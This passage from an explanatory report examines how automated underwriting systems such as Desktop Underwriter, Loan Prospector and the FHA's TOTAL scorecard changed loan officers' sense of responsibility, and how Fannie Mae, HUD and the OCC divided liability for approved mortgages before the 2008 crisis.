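| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit (yuan) | 13,377 | 13,153 |

The officers' changes raised the profit on 52 percent of the loans, but a few bad decisions were very costly. On average, the changes lowered profit by about 0.5 percent of the amount lent. This estimate is rough because nobody saw what would have happened on the AI's terms. The economists assumed that each borrower would have repaid the same share of a smaller loan at a higher rate. They also credited the AI with profit on loans it had recommended denying, which an AI-only lender would not have made. The sample leaves out everyone the officers refused, so it cannot show whether the officers turned away good customers.

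In the study, officers added more value when their notes contained information the system lacked, such as a son's promise to help pay the interest on his father's loan. They added less when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. They also did worse with borrowers in unfamiliar industries, at the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. Difficult files and tiredness explained more of the variation in their results than either incentives or extra information did.

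*Out of Balance?* (2025) examined 20,734 applications at a company that lent to very small businesses and used a risk score to recommend whether to screen each applicant by video call or in person. More experienced evaluators followed the recommendation less often.

Lenders' incentives also affect officers' work. In July 2024, the Chinese company began explicitly counting the default rate on officers' loans in their evaluations. Afterwards, officers gained more from the information they collected, and most of the problems with their incentives shrank. But difficult files and tiredness did more damage than before, perhaps because the policy made the job more demanding.

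## Why did loan officers come to see an approval as the system's decision?

Officially, DU and LP only made recommendations, and a lender could still refuse a borrower they had approved, but people in the business often talked as if the software had decided. A.W. Pickel, the Kansas lender who told American Banker about four-minute evaluations in the late 1990s, sounded less enthusiastic in *Interview with A.W. Pickel* (2020). The interview is part of a Duke University oral history project in which students interviewed people who had worked in mortgages before the 2008 crisis. Pickel said that if DU or LP issued an approval, "people didn't care". He said they got so used to relying on the systems that they stopped using common sense, which he thought had contributed to the crisis.

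Pickel described a loss of felt responsibility, which is a person's sense that a decision and its results are theirs. Accountability means having to explain a decision or bear its consequences, whatever one feels about it. A lender that barely reviewed an approved file could still have to buy the loan back.

Pickel praised the systems for ignoring a borrower's race and sex. But his memory may not be reliable on every point. He also said that the systems approved almost everything when they first came out, which is hard to reconcile with Freddie Mac's tests, in which the 1995 version of LP was much stricter than later ones. He was in a better position to see how the people around him behaved than to judge how strict the software was.

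Michael Larkin, a former underwriter, made a similar complaint in National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage Technology … Taking the Red Pill* (2013). He wrote that underwriters used to read a loan's documents and make a decision, or list conditions, in 30 to 45 minutes. The process was never perfect, but it kept them "alert and vigilant" because decisions rested on their recommendations. Once lenders had DU, loan officers complained to their sales managers when an underwriter asked for something that DU had not. The underwriter then had to explain that DU could not see mismatched signatures or correction fluid on a pay stub.

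Larkin had also been chief underwriter at two companies that sold fraud-checking tools, which lenders bought to cover such gaps. These tools flag possible problems in a file but do not approve anything, yet he had often heard underwriters and executives say that one of them had "approved" a loan. The habit of crediting software with approvals therefore can't have come only from the word "accept" on an LP report. Larkin's recollections from a long career are good evidence that the habit existed, but poor evidence of how common it was.

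### What loan officers had decided before

Under manual underwriting, an American loan officer could turn a customer away, but only an underwriter could approve a mortgage. Pickel said he started his own company partly to have control over closings. He described a customer whose moving truck has already arrived when the loan officer calls to say that the underwriter is behind and there is no approval. Rocke Andrews, an Arizona mortgage broker, recalled in Duke University's *Interview with Rocke Andrews* (2020) that he would put a whole file together, send it off and hope the underwriter would like it.

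But loan officers and brokers did lose the job of vouching for the customer. Michael Azzarello, who became a loan officer near Chicago in 1976, said in Duke University's *Interview with Michael Azzarello, CMB* (2020) that he had learned to lend money as if it were his own. Andrews recalled that in the mid-1990s underwriters would ask him, "Would you lend this borrower your money?" He would say yes and give reasons, such as a better credit record or a pay rise on the way. By answering, a broker put some of his own credibility behind the borrower. DU and LP did not require such an answer, so nobody had to vouch for the borrower on an ordinary loan.

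### A broker who became more responsible

Andrews also gives the best evidence against Pickel. After a week's training at Freddie Mac, he taught LP to other brokers for their trade association from the early 2000s. He said brokers had to understand that the result was only as good as the information they entered. Customers would report an income, but their tax returns would show almost none because they had written everything off. He considered turning such answers into usable figures a central part of the broker's job.

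One lender he worked with, InterFirst, went further and gave his company what it called validation, which let his staff check an automated approval against the documents and close the loan themselves. Andrews said that this made them in effect the final underwriter, and that they might have to buy back a bad loan. His processors therefore acted as a check on his loan officers. Lenders also sent him quarterly reports that covered, for example, how often their underwriters had to step in on his files. Brokers had no such authority over the final decision under manual underwriting, so in this case automated approval gave a broker more responsibility.

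But brokers were mostly responsible for the figures. If a system approved a couple whose debts took 48 percent of their income, a careful broker would check that they really earned $5,000 and owed $2,400 a month. He did not have to judge whether they could live on what was left, and Andrews's own training discouraged him from adding to the file. Brokers learned to enter only the necessary information and to rely on the system's findings for the approval.

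Pickel and Andrews could both be right if people stopped worrying about whether the loan was wise but still worried about whether the paperwork would hold up. Larkin's story about DU's checklist fits this too. But the Duke interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, more than a decade after the crisis, and the speakers mostly owned or managed lending businesses. They had time to settle on a version of events, and some reason to prefer one that put the blame elsewhere. There seems to be no 1990s survey of how responsible mortgage officers felt for their loans, before or after their employers adopted DU or LP.

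### Consultants at a German bank

The most relevant study of how lending staff felt covers a different kind of loan and a much stricter system. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) examined a German banking group with about 9,000 branches, which they call Main Finance. In 2019 they interviewed 39 of the bank's loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending software. They also sat in on meetings and read internal reports.

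The bank's consultants once did the work of both an American loan officer and an underwriter. They met the customer, decided whether to lend and set the terms. The supplier's first software gave them recommendations, which they could change or ignore. A version launched in 2017 took over the decision on loans of up to $100,000, mostly unsecured loans for things like renovations, cars and holidays. The consultant now types in the customer's details, gets an answer within minutes and passes it on. Nobody at the branch can overrule it, and neither the consultants nor their managers know how the system reaches its answer.

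The bank automated loan decisions partly because online banks were faster and cheaper. It was also short of trained consultants, had too many people at its front desks, and blamed its high default rate on consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions.

The study illustrates the change with a customer called Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and a consultant called Sarah, who has known him for years. Under the old method, she would notice that he sometimes overdrew his account and still owed money to another bank, but lend to him anyway. Under the new one, the system refuses him because of his existing debts, and Sarah has to say no even if he offers to pay a higher interest rate.

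Consultants who had worked under the old method were unhappy about this. Some had thought of themselves as problem solvers who made customers' dreams come true, and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor. Now they described themselves as data entry assistants. One said the system took away the power to act decisively and that anyone could do what remained of the job. Some put their effort into other work, such as selling savings plans or calling customers who had applied for a loan elsewhere. Some also altered entries to get a different result, and the software company watched for this.

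Newcomers liked the system. Many had come from the front desk, where they had greeted customers and filled in transfer forms, and they could now work as loan consultants after a short training course. When the system refused a customer, they could show the customer the result, and that ended the argument. One said that the consultant no longer made the decision and so "you can't actually make mistakes". Strich and colleagues call this responsibility transfer. They worry that staff who have never judged a loan will not notice when the system gets one wrong.

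Both groups had the same job and the same software, so the software alone can't explain why they felt differently. The experienced consultants had lost a power they valued and tended to resent the loss. The newcomers, who had never had that power and had gained a better job, most clearly handed responsibility to the system.

Something similar may have happened in American mortgage lending during the boom. Michael Smith, a Florida broker, recalled in Duke University's *Interview with Michael Smith* (2021) that mechanics and shop assistants were joining the business because they had heard how much money there was in it. He had started in much the same way, answering an advertisement for a loan officer without knowing what one was. People like this had never worked in an office where an underwriter read every file.

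The German study is limited as evidence about DU and LP, mainly because American lenders could overrule the system's result and the German consultants could not. It also covers one bank at one time, and German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing people or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks, which may have made the newcomers more relaxed. The study was about how consultants saw their profession, so responsibility came up only in passing. Newcomers mainly handed over responsibility for refusals, and the study does not report how anyone felt when a customer whom the system had approved failed to repay.

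### Did the hidden rules matter?

It is hard to feel that a decision is yours if you cannot explain it. DU's and LP's rules were secret, and Azzarello, who was selling for the lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker by 2006, spoke of loans having to meet the criteria in "that black box". One of the German newcomers admitted to struggling to give refused customers a convincing reason.

But the German system's rules were just as hidden from the experienced consultants, who reacted differently. An underwriter's reasoning had also been a mystery to brokers like Andrews long before LP. Secrecy matters most when a lender refuses someone, because customers rarely ask why they were approved. Secrecy may have made it harder for an underwriter to argue with an "accept", since there was no visible reasoning to find fault with, but it does not explain why people stopped worrying about loans the system had approved.

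### Could anyone say no?

This explanation fits the German bank well, because its consultants could not change the result and so had no decision to feel responsible for. But American lenders could refuse a loan the system had approved, and Bhutta and colleagues found that they still did so in the late 2010s.

Using this power could be unpleasant. Larkin's underwriters had to fight the loan officer and the sales manager for the right to ask a question. In *IndyMac*, the Center for Responsible Lending's report on a large mortgage lender, former underwriters said their superiors had hampered their reviews. One, Audrey Streater, recalled, "I would reject a loan and the insanity would begin". The Center is a consumer group that campaigns against abusive lending, and it was reporting the complaints of people who had left the company. They were also complaining about managers, who can overrule an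 underwriter with or without software.

Richard Bitner, a former subprime lender, explained in HousingWire how an approval could become nearly binding. By 2004, most subprime lenders had their own automated systems and "stood behind" them. If the property value and the application checked out, an approved loan would almost certainly go through. When a lender discovered that a borrower's credit had worsened since the approval, it could refuse the loan and upset the broker, or lend to someone who no longer qualified. Lenders were competing hard for brokers' business, and a broker had little use for a system whose approvals the lender honoured only sometimes. Bitner was writing about subprime systems, so his account may fit DU and LP less well.

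DU and LP also changed which decision an underwriter had to defend. Underwriters used to have to justify approving a heavily indebted borrower. With an "accept" from the system, they could rely on it to approve the loan and needed a reason to refuse. Even for underwriters with full power to refuse, doing so now took more work and might anger someone in the sales department.

### Was it the speed?

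None of the Duke interviewees said that they felt less responsible because the answer came quickly. *Mortgage Industry's Need for Speed Played Big Role in Crisis*, an American Banker opinion piece by a former Freddie Mac employee, blames the industry's haste and traces the crisis back to the arrival of LP and DU. Speed is a plausible explanation, because someone who has spent an hour on a file probably cares more about the outcome than someone who has spent a minute. But Larkin's manual reviews also took less than an hour, and he said the underwriters were vigilant because their recommendation counted.

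The order of the work may have mattered more. Andrews pointed out that a broker used to learn the result only after collecting all the documents, whereas with an automated system he knew the result at the start and then had to document it. A processor who collects pay stubs after the decision is looking to support an answer that the customer and the estate agent have already heard, rather than finding out what the customer earns, and a discrepancy becomes bad news that someone has to deliver.

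Speed also let lenders handle more loans, and being busy made people less particular. As subprime lending grew, Andrews said, lenders' representatives came to his office, took applications straight from his loan officers and sent back approvals without his staff doing any of the work. He and his fellow owners were a little worried about the loans, but they had so much business that they welcomed the help.

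### Commission pay

Pickel put a loan officer's commission at between 0.85 and 2 percent of the loan if the officer found the customer, and 0.25 to 0.5 percent if the company did. These are recent rates, but they show the size of the incentive. On a $200,000 mortgage, an officer who finds the customer earns between $1,700 and $4,000 if the loan closes and nothing if it does not.

Suppose the commission is 1 percent and the officer doubts that a couple can keep up the payments on a $200,000 loan that DU has approved. Persuading them to borrow $150,000 instead would cost the officer $500, and talking them out of buying would cost $2,000. Keeping quiet would cost nothing, at least for the moment, and would be easier if the officer believed that the system had already settled the question.

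Before the crisis, many brokers also earned a yield spread, a payment from the lender that rose with the interest rate the borrower accepted. Andrew Peach, who managed lending at Bank of America and later worked for a Lehman Brothers subsidiary, said in Duke University's *Interview with Andrew Peach* (2020) that people who got comfortable with inflating a customer's rate found it easier to ignore an income that sounded too high, and could even tell themselves they were helping someone buy a house. Peach did not mention automated underwriting.

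Commission alone cannot explain the change, because loan officers also earned it under manual underwriting and already had a reason to want every loan approved. An automated approval gave them something to cite when an underwriter hesitated. In Larkin's account, they used DU's checklist this way.

Peach also said that loan officers cared about their customers, partly because they depended on repeat business and on referrals from estate agents and builders. This dependence would have encouraged them to be pleasant, honest and punctual. It gave them much less reason to worry about defaults, because an agent will remember a smooth closing but may never hear that the buyer stopped paying three years later.

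Brokers often did not hear how their loans turned out either. Andrews said that he usually never saw a loan again after closing and did not know who had kept up their payments. Some customers refinanced two or three times in a year, so even the lenders who bought his loans could not tell how they would have performed. Brokers who never learned which loans had failed had few chances to feel responsible for them. This was true however the lender had underwritten the loan, but it meant that nothing later corrected the impression that an approved loan was a good one.

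### Relief from the buyer

Hank Cunningham, who founded a mortgage company in North Carolina in 1990, described the change in Duke University's *Interview with Hank Cunningham* (2020). He said that lenders used to have to interpret Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's written guidelines, and risked having to buy a loan back if the buyer read them differently. Then the two companies introduced their systems and encouraged lenders to rely on the findings and collect only the documents the system asked for. He thought this was when lenders began to demand less paperwork from borrowers. He dated the systems to about 1998, which is close to when most lenders adopted them, though they were introduced roughly three years earlier.

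This explanation fits the evidence better than the others. The relief came with the systems, so it can explain a change in the 1990s, which commission cannot. It applied to approvals, while hidden rules mattered most for refusals. It would also produce the narrow kind of responsibility that Andrews described, because the lender still had to answer for the figures it entered. An underwriter who once had to worry whether a buyer would accept her reasons for approving a borrower at 42 percent could stop worrying, and her employer encouraged her to.

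People who could still lose their own money seem to have stayed more careful. Cunningham could have sold loans made without checking income or assets to larger lenders, but he refused to make them because he feared having to buy them back with his own money. Andrews set up his checks while he was answerable for the loans he validated. Smith's company, by contrast, arranged loans that closed in a bank's name. He said that when loans with very low initial payments ruined some of his customers, the business faced no repercussions: "technically, it really wasn't on us". But he also said that he felt a heavier responsibility as an owner, who could lose his licence, than he had as an employee who just handled his clients.

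Four or five interviews cannot settle the matter. A cautious person may be more likely to set up a company like Cunningham's, and a lender who survived the crisis may remember being more careful than he was. But Peach, who had worked on a much larger scale, also thought that people act less responsibly when they can make money from a loan without carrying any of the risk.

### Or was it the investor's decision?

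Some people in the business attributed approvals to commercial pressure rather than to a machine. Peters (2009), in *Q&A with a Loan Underwriter*, interviewed an anonymous underwriter who had worked in lending since 1985. The underwriter said the instructions were to approve a loan as long as an investor was going to buy it, and that if the lender refused, a competitor would make the loan and drive the lender out of business. The underwriter had also heard many stories of colleagues who risked losing their jobs if they did not approve a loan. The interview does not mention automated underwriting.

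Unlike the people Pickel described, who had stopped looking at the loans, the anonymous underwriter and their colleagues did look, were appalled, and approved them anyway.

Andrews described the same thing from the broker's side. In the mid-2000s, he saw an application from someone with a credit score of 580 who wanted to buy an investment property with no money down. Underwriters used to ask him whether he would lend an applicant his own money, and he would never have lent it to this person. But he and his colleagues assumed that Wall Street knew what it was doing, because it was putting so much money into such loans. If he warned customers that a loan might not suit them, they told him that plenty of other brokers would arrange it. He felt he had a duty to explain the dangers but no right to decide who got the loan. Smith described a chain of command with Wall Street at the top and brokers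 at the bottom, and compared himself to a mechanic who can only use the tools he is given.

For the riskiest loans of the 2000s, the investor explanation is probably the stronger one. Witnesses who remember thinking a loan was bad tend to say they went ahead because someone was willing to buy it. This explanation also suits them, since it moves the blame from the person who arranged the loan to a bank in New York.

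For an ordinary loan that went through DU or LP, the system's approval was almost the same as the investor's. An officer who said that LP had approved a loan may simply have meant that Freddie Mac would buy it.

Each explanation can also work without the other. The anonymous underwriter and Smith passed responsibility to investors without mentioning any software. At the German bank, defaults hurt the bank's own profits and no outside investor is mentioned, yet newcomers still passed responsibility to the system. Larkin's fraud-checking tools are probably the best American evidence that software could have this effect by itself. No investor had promised to buy a loan because it passed one of these checks, but underwriters still said the tool had approved it.

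## What did the lender still promise when the system approved a loan?

The lender still had to make promises about a loan when it sold it, even though staff might say that DU had approved it. An approval excused the lender from answering for its judgement of the borrower, but not for the facts it had entered. Almost all of the responsibility for those facts fell on the firm, not on the person who took the application.

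### The waiver for approved loans

Fannie Mae sets out the terms in its selling guide, which is part of its contract with lenders. Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025) says that it "will not require the lender to represent and warrant" that a loan meets the guide's rules on the borrower's creditworthiness and on whether Fannie Mae can buy this kind of loan, if DU returns "Approve/Eligible" on the final submission. This wording is from November 2025, but the same sentence appears in the March 2017 edition.

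Both editions are from after the crisis, so they are weak evidence of the exact wording before 2008. Lenders do seem to have had similar relief earlier. When LP accepted a loan, Freddie Mac bought it without further analysis, and Hank Cunningham remembered both companies encouraging lenders to rely on the findings. Government forms from 2004 and 2005 also divide responsibility in much the same way. The broad terms therefore probably predate the crisis, but some details may not have applied in the 1990s. For example, the 2025 edition gives lenders extra relief when approved electronic services have confirmed a borrower's income, job or savings.

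The waiver has conditions. All the data must be "complete, accurate, and not fraudulent" and match the final terms of the loan. The lender must have documents that support the figures and must have resolved every condition in DU's report. Some conditions are clerical, such as giving the right case number and paying the right fees.

The lender is also still bound by its promises about the house, including its condition and value, unless Fannie Mae has granted separate relief. A loan that DU did not fully approve gets no waiver, even if the lender's underwriter thinks it is sound.

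Fannie Mae's accuracy condition makes no exception for a lender that did not know the data were wrong. If a borrower's forged pay stub fooled a careful underwriter, the lender would still lose the waiver.

### Two loans that each lose $80,000

Suppose a lender sells Fannie Mae two $200,000 mortgages, both approved by DU. Both borrowers soon stop paying, and each house brings in $120,000 after costs. Ignoring missed interest and the small amount each borrower had repaid, each loan has lost $80,000.

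On the first loan, the application listed the borrower's income as $6,000 a month, but the borrower earned $4,500. With monthly debt payments of $2,400, DU calculated a debt-to-income ratio of 40 percent, when the true ratio was 53 percent. The lender had promised that the data were accurate, so Fannie Mae can make it buy the loan back for $200,000. The lender recovers $120,000 from the house and bears the $80,000 loss, even if the borrower stopped paying because of an illness unrelated to the false income.

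On the second loan, the reported income was accurate, the documents were genuine, and the lender had met every condition. The borrower then lost a job. Fannie Mae bears the $80,000 loss, less anything a mortgage insurer pays, and the lender owes nothing.

The lender would have been in the same position on both loans if its underwriter had approved them by hand under the written guidelines. The waiver made a difference when the facts were true but the approval was open to dispute. Take the underwriter who approved a borrower at 42 percent because of steady savings. If Fannie Mae later decided that the savings were not a good enough reason, it could argue that the loan had never met its guidelines. After a DU approval, it had given up that argument. The table shows who would bear the $80,000 in each case:

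| What the buyer finds | Approved by hand | Approved by DU |
|---|---|---|
| All facts true, loan clearly within the guidelines | Fannie Mae | Fannie Mae |
| All facts true, but weak reasons for an exception | Lender | Fannie Mae |
| Income false | Lender | Lender |
| Lender misdescribed the house | Lender | Lender |

Only the row that depends on the underwriter's judgement of the borrower changes. A lender that used DU had less reason to pay someone to weigh a household's debts against its savings, but as much reason as before to check the household's pay stubs.

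Losing the waiver was riskiest for the lender on loans with high debt ratios, because the lender was then promising again that the loan met the written guidelines. A loan with a 50 percent ratio, which only DU's approval had made acceptable, would probably fail them. An error in the data could therefore expose the lender to a complaint about the debt ratio as well as one about the error.

Dividing the risk this way seems reasonable. Fannie Mae wrote DU's rules and kept them secret, so holding lenders responsible for the results would have been odd. The lender dealt with the borrower and could check a pay stub much more cheaply than Fannie Mae could.

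### Did an approval let the lender stop reading?

Fannie Mae's terms, at least in their later form, did not let the lender rely solely on an approval from Desktop Underwriter (DU). Fannie Mae's *Invalidation of Limited Waiver of Representations and Warranties* (2015) requires the lender to review the whole underwriting file for information that DU did not have or that contradicts what DU was given. If the lender finds any, it must act, for instance by investigating further. It may have to set DU's recommendation aside if there are grounds for a different decision.

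If similar terms applied when Michael Larkin was an underwriter, his colleagues who asked about mismatched signatures were protecting their employer, and the loan officers who complained that DU had not required an explanation were putting the waiver at risk.

DU also sends warnings about possible errors. One appears when a lender has resubmitted a loan unusually often, which can mean that someone is changing the figures until the loan passes. But Fannie Mae tells lenders in its current guide that the absence of a warning does not mean it has accepted the data.

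The duty to review the file covers only what someone put in it. Suppose a customer tells the loan officer that her overtime will end in the spring, and the officer does not write it down. Her pay stubs are genuine, so an underwriter who reads every page will find nothing wrong. Fannie Mae could argue that the data were not "complete", but it would have trouble proving what the officer had heard.

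### Loans insured by the government

The FHA insures the lender, or whoever later owns the loan, against default, but does not buy mortgages itself. In its Direct Endorsement programme, the lender's own underwriter decides whether a loan qualifies. Within 60 days of closing, the lender sends the paperwork to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which runs the FHA. HUD therefore depends heavily on what people at the lender have signed.

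The Code of Federal Regulations' *Insurance of mortgage*, in the version in force from early 2004, normally required the underwriter to certify a personal review of both the appraisal and the credit application. If TOTAL, the FHA's scorecard, found the borrower an acceptable risk, the underwriter did not have to certify a personal review of the credit application.

The lender's certification on form HUD-92900-A depended on whether TOTAL had accepted the loan. If it had, a representative of the lender certified "the integrity of the data supplied by the lender", and also that the loan was eligible for insurance and that an underwriter had reviewed any appraisal. If TOTAL had referred the loan, or an underwriter had assessed it by hand, the underwriter certified having personally reviewed the application and all the documents, and having "used due diligence in underwriting this mortgage". Both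 statements are the same in HUD (2004) and HUD (2005), successive editions of the form.

The paperwork also recorded the software in the underwriter's place. HUD gave each underwriter an identification number, but in its user guide for TOTAL, the FHA told lenders to enter the scorecard's identifier, ZFHA, on accepted loans instead. Loan officers who said the system had approved a loan were describing fairly accurately what the government's form recorded about the borrower's credit.

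An accepted borrower also had to supply less evidence. The lender had to ask about gaps in employment only if they were longer than 60 days, compared with 30 days for a referred borrower. It did not need an explanation for past debts that had gone to collection, though it still needed proof that the borrower had paid off any court judgments. It could also skip the separate check on whether the borrower had paid rent on time.

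In return, the lender had to keep the data current. It had to resubmit the loan if the borrower's income or savings fell, if the price or terms changed, or if it learned of a missing debt of more than $100 a month. If it discovered certain problems, such as a recent foreclosure missing from the credit report, it had to treat the accepted loan as a referral. The FHA said that the lender then became "accountable for the credit and ratio warranties". This implies that the lender was not accountable for them while the acceptance stood, similar to Fannie Mae's waiver.

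The lender also had to make sure documents were authentic. If an employer faxed a pay record, the lender had to examine the banner at the top of the page to see where it came from. A printed web page had to show its address and the time of printing. In its underwriting handbook, HUD (2003) barred lenders from using income or credit documents that had passed through interested third parties, such as estate agents, builders and sellers, or through their equipment. A commissioned loan officer also had an interest in the sale but was presumably not a third party, because the officer worked for the lender.

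If the two $200,000 loans had been FHA loans, the insurance would have covered the one with true data. The lender's certification of the other would have been wrong because the income was false, but the consequences are harder to predict than with Fannie Mae. HUD could review the file after insuring the loan, put the lender on probation or end its right to approve loans in the programme. Lenders allowed to insure loans without first sending HUD the file also agreed to indemnify HUD for its losses, under conditions set by law.

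A lender deceived by a borrower might have a better defence here. Elsewhere in the form, the lender certified that the borrower's information was true "to the best of the lender's knowledge and belief". The certification for accepted loans has no such phrase, so the form alone does not settle how much the lender's ignorance would excuse.

HUD did not let lenders reject anyone on the basis of a TOTAL result. Its current rules, in *TOTAL Scorecard*, also bar lenders from accepting a loan based solely on TOTAL's assessment.

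### What the bank regulator asked of managers

While Fannie Mae and the FHA were concerned with each loan, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was concerned with whether a bank understood the scoring model it was using. In May 1997, it sent the banks' chief executives a bulletin on the subject, covering models for all kinds of consumer credit, including home mortgages (OCC, 1997). In its news release, the OCC said that banks should evaluate models they had bought as carefully as those they had built.

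Managers had to understand the models thoroughly, use them only for their intended purpose, and check regularly that borrowers were repaying as predicted. If a model's performance got worse, they had to respond, for instance by changing the cutoff score or developing a new model. They also had to make sure the models complied with fair lending law.

The OCC issued the bulletin because its examiners had found that some banks had not trained their staff to monitor a model or could not track its results. Some had used models on products, applicants or regions the models were not designed for, and others overrode the score too often.

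The warning about overrides may have led managers to discourage underwriters from disagreeing with a score. But the OCC also told managers to review how the overrides performed. A bank that did this could learn whether its underwriters were spotting risks that the score didn't reflect. Suppose a bank approved 40 of its 1,000 loans despite a failing score. If four of those defaulted, compared with ten of the other 960, the overrides would look like a bad idea, though four defaults are too few to prove much.

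A bank using LP or DU could follow only part of this advice. It could compare predictions with results for the loans it tracked, but it could not thoroughly understand a formula that Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae kept secret. The later rules for TOTAL required lenders to certify that they would not reverse engineer the scorecard.

The bulletin also left out much of the mortgage industry. It applied to national banks, and the OCC extended it to federal savings associations only in 2015. It did not cover independent mortgage companies, the largest of which was Countrywide, according to Pafenberg. BankersOnline advised all banks that used scores to learn from the problems the examiners had found, but banks the OCC did not supervise could ignore the bulletin.

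### What fell on the loan officer?

These documents gave the loan officer very little personal responsibility. The lender, as a company, made the promises to Fannie Mae, and the OCC addressed its instructions to management. The lender's representative signed the FHA's form, as did the underwriter on referred loans and an officer of the lender, who certified after closing that he or she had personally reviewed the loan documents. None of them had to be the person who had sold the loan.

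The loan officer appears in the form mainly as the employee who got the information from the borrower. The lender certified that one of its employees or an authorised agent had obtained this information directly from the borrower. On loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, the lender also had to name any agents, such as a broker, who had gathered information for it, and it accepted responsibility for their "omissions, errors, or acts".

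The loan officer had a duty not to lie. The form warned that federal law set severe penalties for fraud or intentional misrepresentation meant to influence a government guarantee or insurance. These penalties applied to an officer who knowingly inflated an income, as well as to the borrower, but not to an officer who only doubted a figure and kept quiet.

Officers could also create a fair lending problem for their bank by helping applicants unevenly. According to American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models*, the OCC warned that a bank could be cited if its staff helped one applicant improve their qualifications before entering the data but did not help others. For example, an officer might advise one customer to pay off a credit card before running the application and say nothing to the next. The model would score both applications by the same rules,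 but the bank would have to explain why only one customer got the advice.

A lender's promises to Fannie Mae or the FHA did not require it to make a loan officer share a loss. Lenders could discipline their own staff, and some may have done so for careless work. On the $200,000 mortgage with the false income, an officer on a 1 percent commission would have earned $2,000, and the lender would have lost $80,000.

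## What happened when automated approval was extended to riskier loans before 2008?

From the late 1990s, automated approval spread to borrowers whom DU and LP would once have sent to an underwriter. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loosened the approval rules in these systems and added results for riskier loans. Subprime lenders, who specialised in borrowers with poor credit, gave brokers access to their own systems, whose rules Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not write. Both kinds of loan defaulted in large numbers once house prices fell.

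### Riskier approvals inside DU and LP

In the 1990s, most prime lenders charged all their customers about the same interest rate, while subprime lenders charged all of theirs more. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, subprime lenders at first took little interest in DU and LP, which seemed less relevant to high-risk borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later moved towards subprime lending.

Fannie Mae added recommendations called Expanded Approval, numbered I to III, to DU for borrowers who fell short of an ordinary approval. Higher levels meant more risk, and Fannie Mae charged more for taking it. Freddie Mac's counterpart was a category called A-minus, for some of the loans that LP marked "caution". A file that would once have needed an underwriter's judgement could now go through at a higher price. A guide from the mortgage lender eLEND (2025) still lists EA-I, EA-II and EA-III among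 the DU results the lender will not accept.

A model used to set charges for risk must predict how large losses will be, not only which borrowers are riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of ordinary borrowers default on a $150,000 loan and each default costs the loan's buyer $45,000. The expected loss is $450 a loan. If 6 percent of a riskier group default, the expected loss is $2,700, and an extra charge of $2,250 covers the difference. But if house prices fall, 15 percent of the riskier group might default at a cost of $60,000 each, for an expected loss of $9,000, far more than the extra charge was set to cover.

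Fannie Mae left its Expanded Approval loans out of the subprime total it gave investors. It reported $4.8 billion of subprime exposure at the end of 2006, when it had $43.3 billion of Expanded Approval loans, according to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) complaint described by National Mortgage News. With loans from MyCommunityMortgage, another Fannie Mae programme, the total in the complaint was more than $57 billion, DS News reported. The SEC's broadest figures were more than $100 billion of subprime loans and $341 billion of a category called Alt-A, according to Fortune (2016). Freddie Mac disclosed between $2 billion and $6 billion of subprime loans, Fortune (2015) reported.

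These figures are allegations from the fraud suits that the SEC (2011) brought against six former executives of the two companies. They also count different things. The Expanded Approval figure is the best guide to what DU approved under the looser rules, because only DU could assign that label.

Whether the loans were subprime depends on the definition. Fannie Mae could call a loan subprime because a subprime lender had made it, while an investor might care only about the borrower's credit score. The National Mortgage News opinion piece suggested that Fannie Mae may not have thought of Expanded Approval loans as subprime at all. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was defending Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac against the charge that they had caused the subprime bubble. It estimated the exposure that the SEC said they had failed to disclose at roughly $300 billion, far below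 the $1.19 trillion that some conservative critics claimed. It also argued that these "subprime-like" loans had a different delinquency record from true subprime loans. The Center was right that the choice of label could change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

The later default rates were poor on any definition. Pinto (2010), in *High LTV, Subprime, and Alt-A Originations 1992-2007*, collected Fannie Mae's own figures for the share of loans in serious delinquency:

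| Type of Fannie Mae loan | Seriously delinquent |
|---|---|
| Credit score below 620 | 16.08% |
| Credit score from 620 to 659 | 11.32% |
| Loan above 90% of the house's value | 11.56% |
| Alt-A | 13.97% |
| Interest-only payments | 17.94% |

Pinto was a critic of the two companies, but these numbers came from Fannie Mae. One loan could fall into several rows, so the rates can't be added together. The table also mixes loans that DU approved with loans that reached Fannie Mae in other ways, so it can't show how well DU chose among risky borrowers. To measure that, one would need to compare DU's approvals with similar loans that people had approved, as Freddie Mac did with its Affordable Gold loans in the 1990s.

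Fannie Mae also owned securities issued by other firms and backed by subprime loans that DU had probably never assessed. An undated National Mortgage News report from the boom years says these securities made up a further 2 percent of its business. Daniel Mudd, then Fannie Mae's chief executive, said the company did enough subprime business to know the market but not enough for it to be a major exposure.

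### Approvals with fewer documents

Mudd told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Alt-A meant an alternative to an A loan, one with some feature that was not typical of a prime mortgage. He described Alt-A and subprime as a minor part of the market early in the decade, before new types of loan multiplied (FCIC, 2010). One common feature of Alt-A loans was reduced documentation, meaning the lender did not collect the usual proof of the borrower's income or savings.

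Requiring fewer documents weakened automated approval more than manual approval, because an underwriter could question an implausible income, whereas DU and LP used whatever figure the loan officer had entered.

The gap between recorded and surveyed incomes was especially wide in California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Nevada and New York. Foote and colleagues cite research by Avery and others which found that average income on mortgage records in these states was up to 30 percent higher than in census survey data in 2005 and 2006, compared with no more than 10 percent higher in 2000. Some of the increase was not fraud. Lenders often recorded only as much income as a borrower needed to qualify, so when house prices rose they had to record more of it, such as a regular bonus. Nobody knows how much of the rest was fraud.

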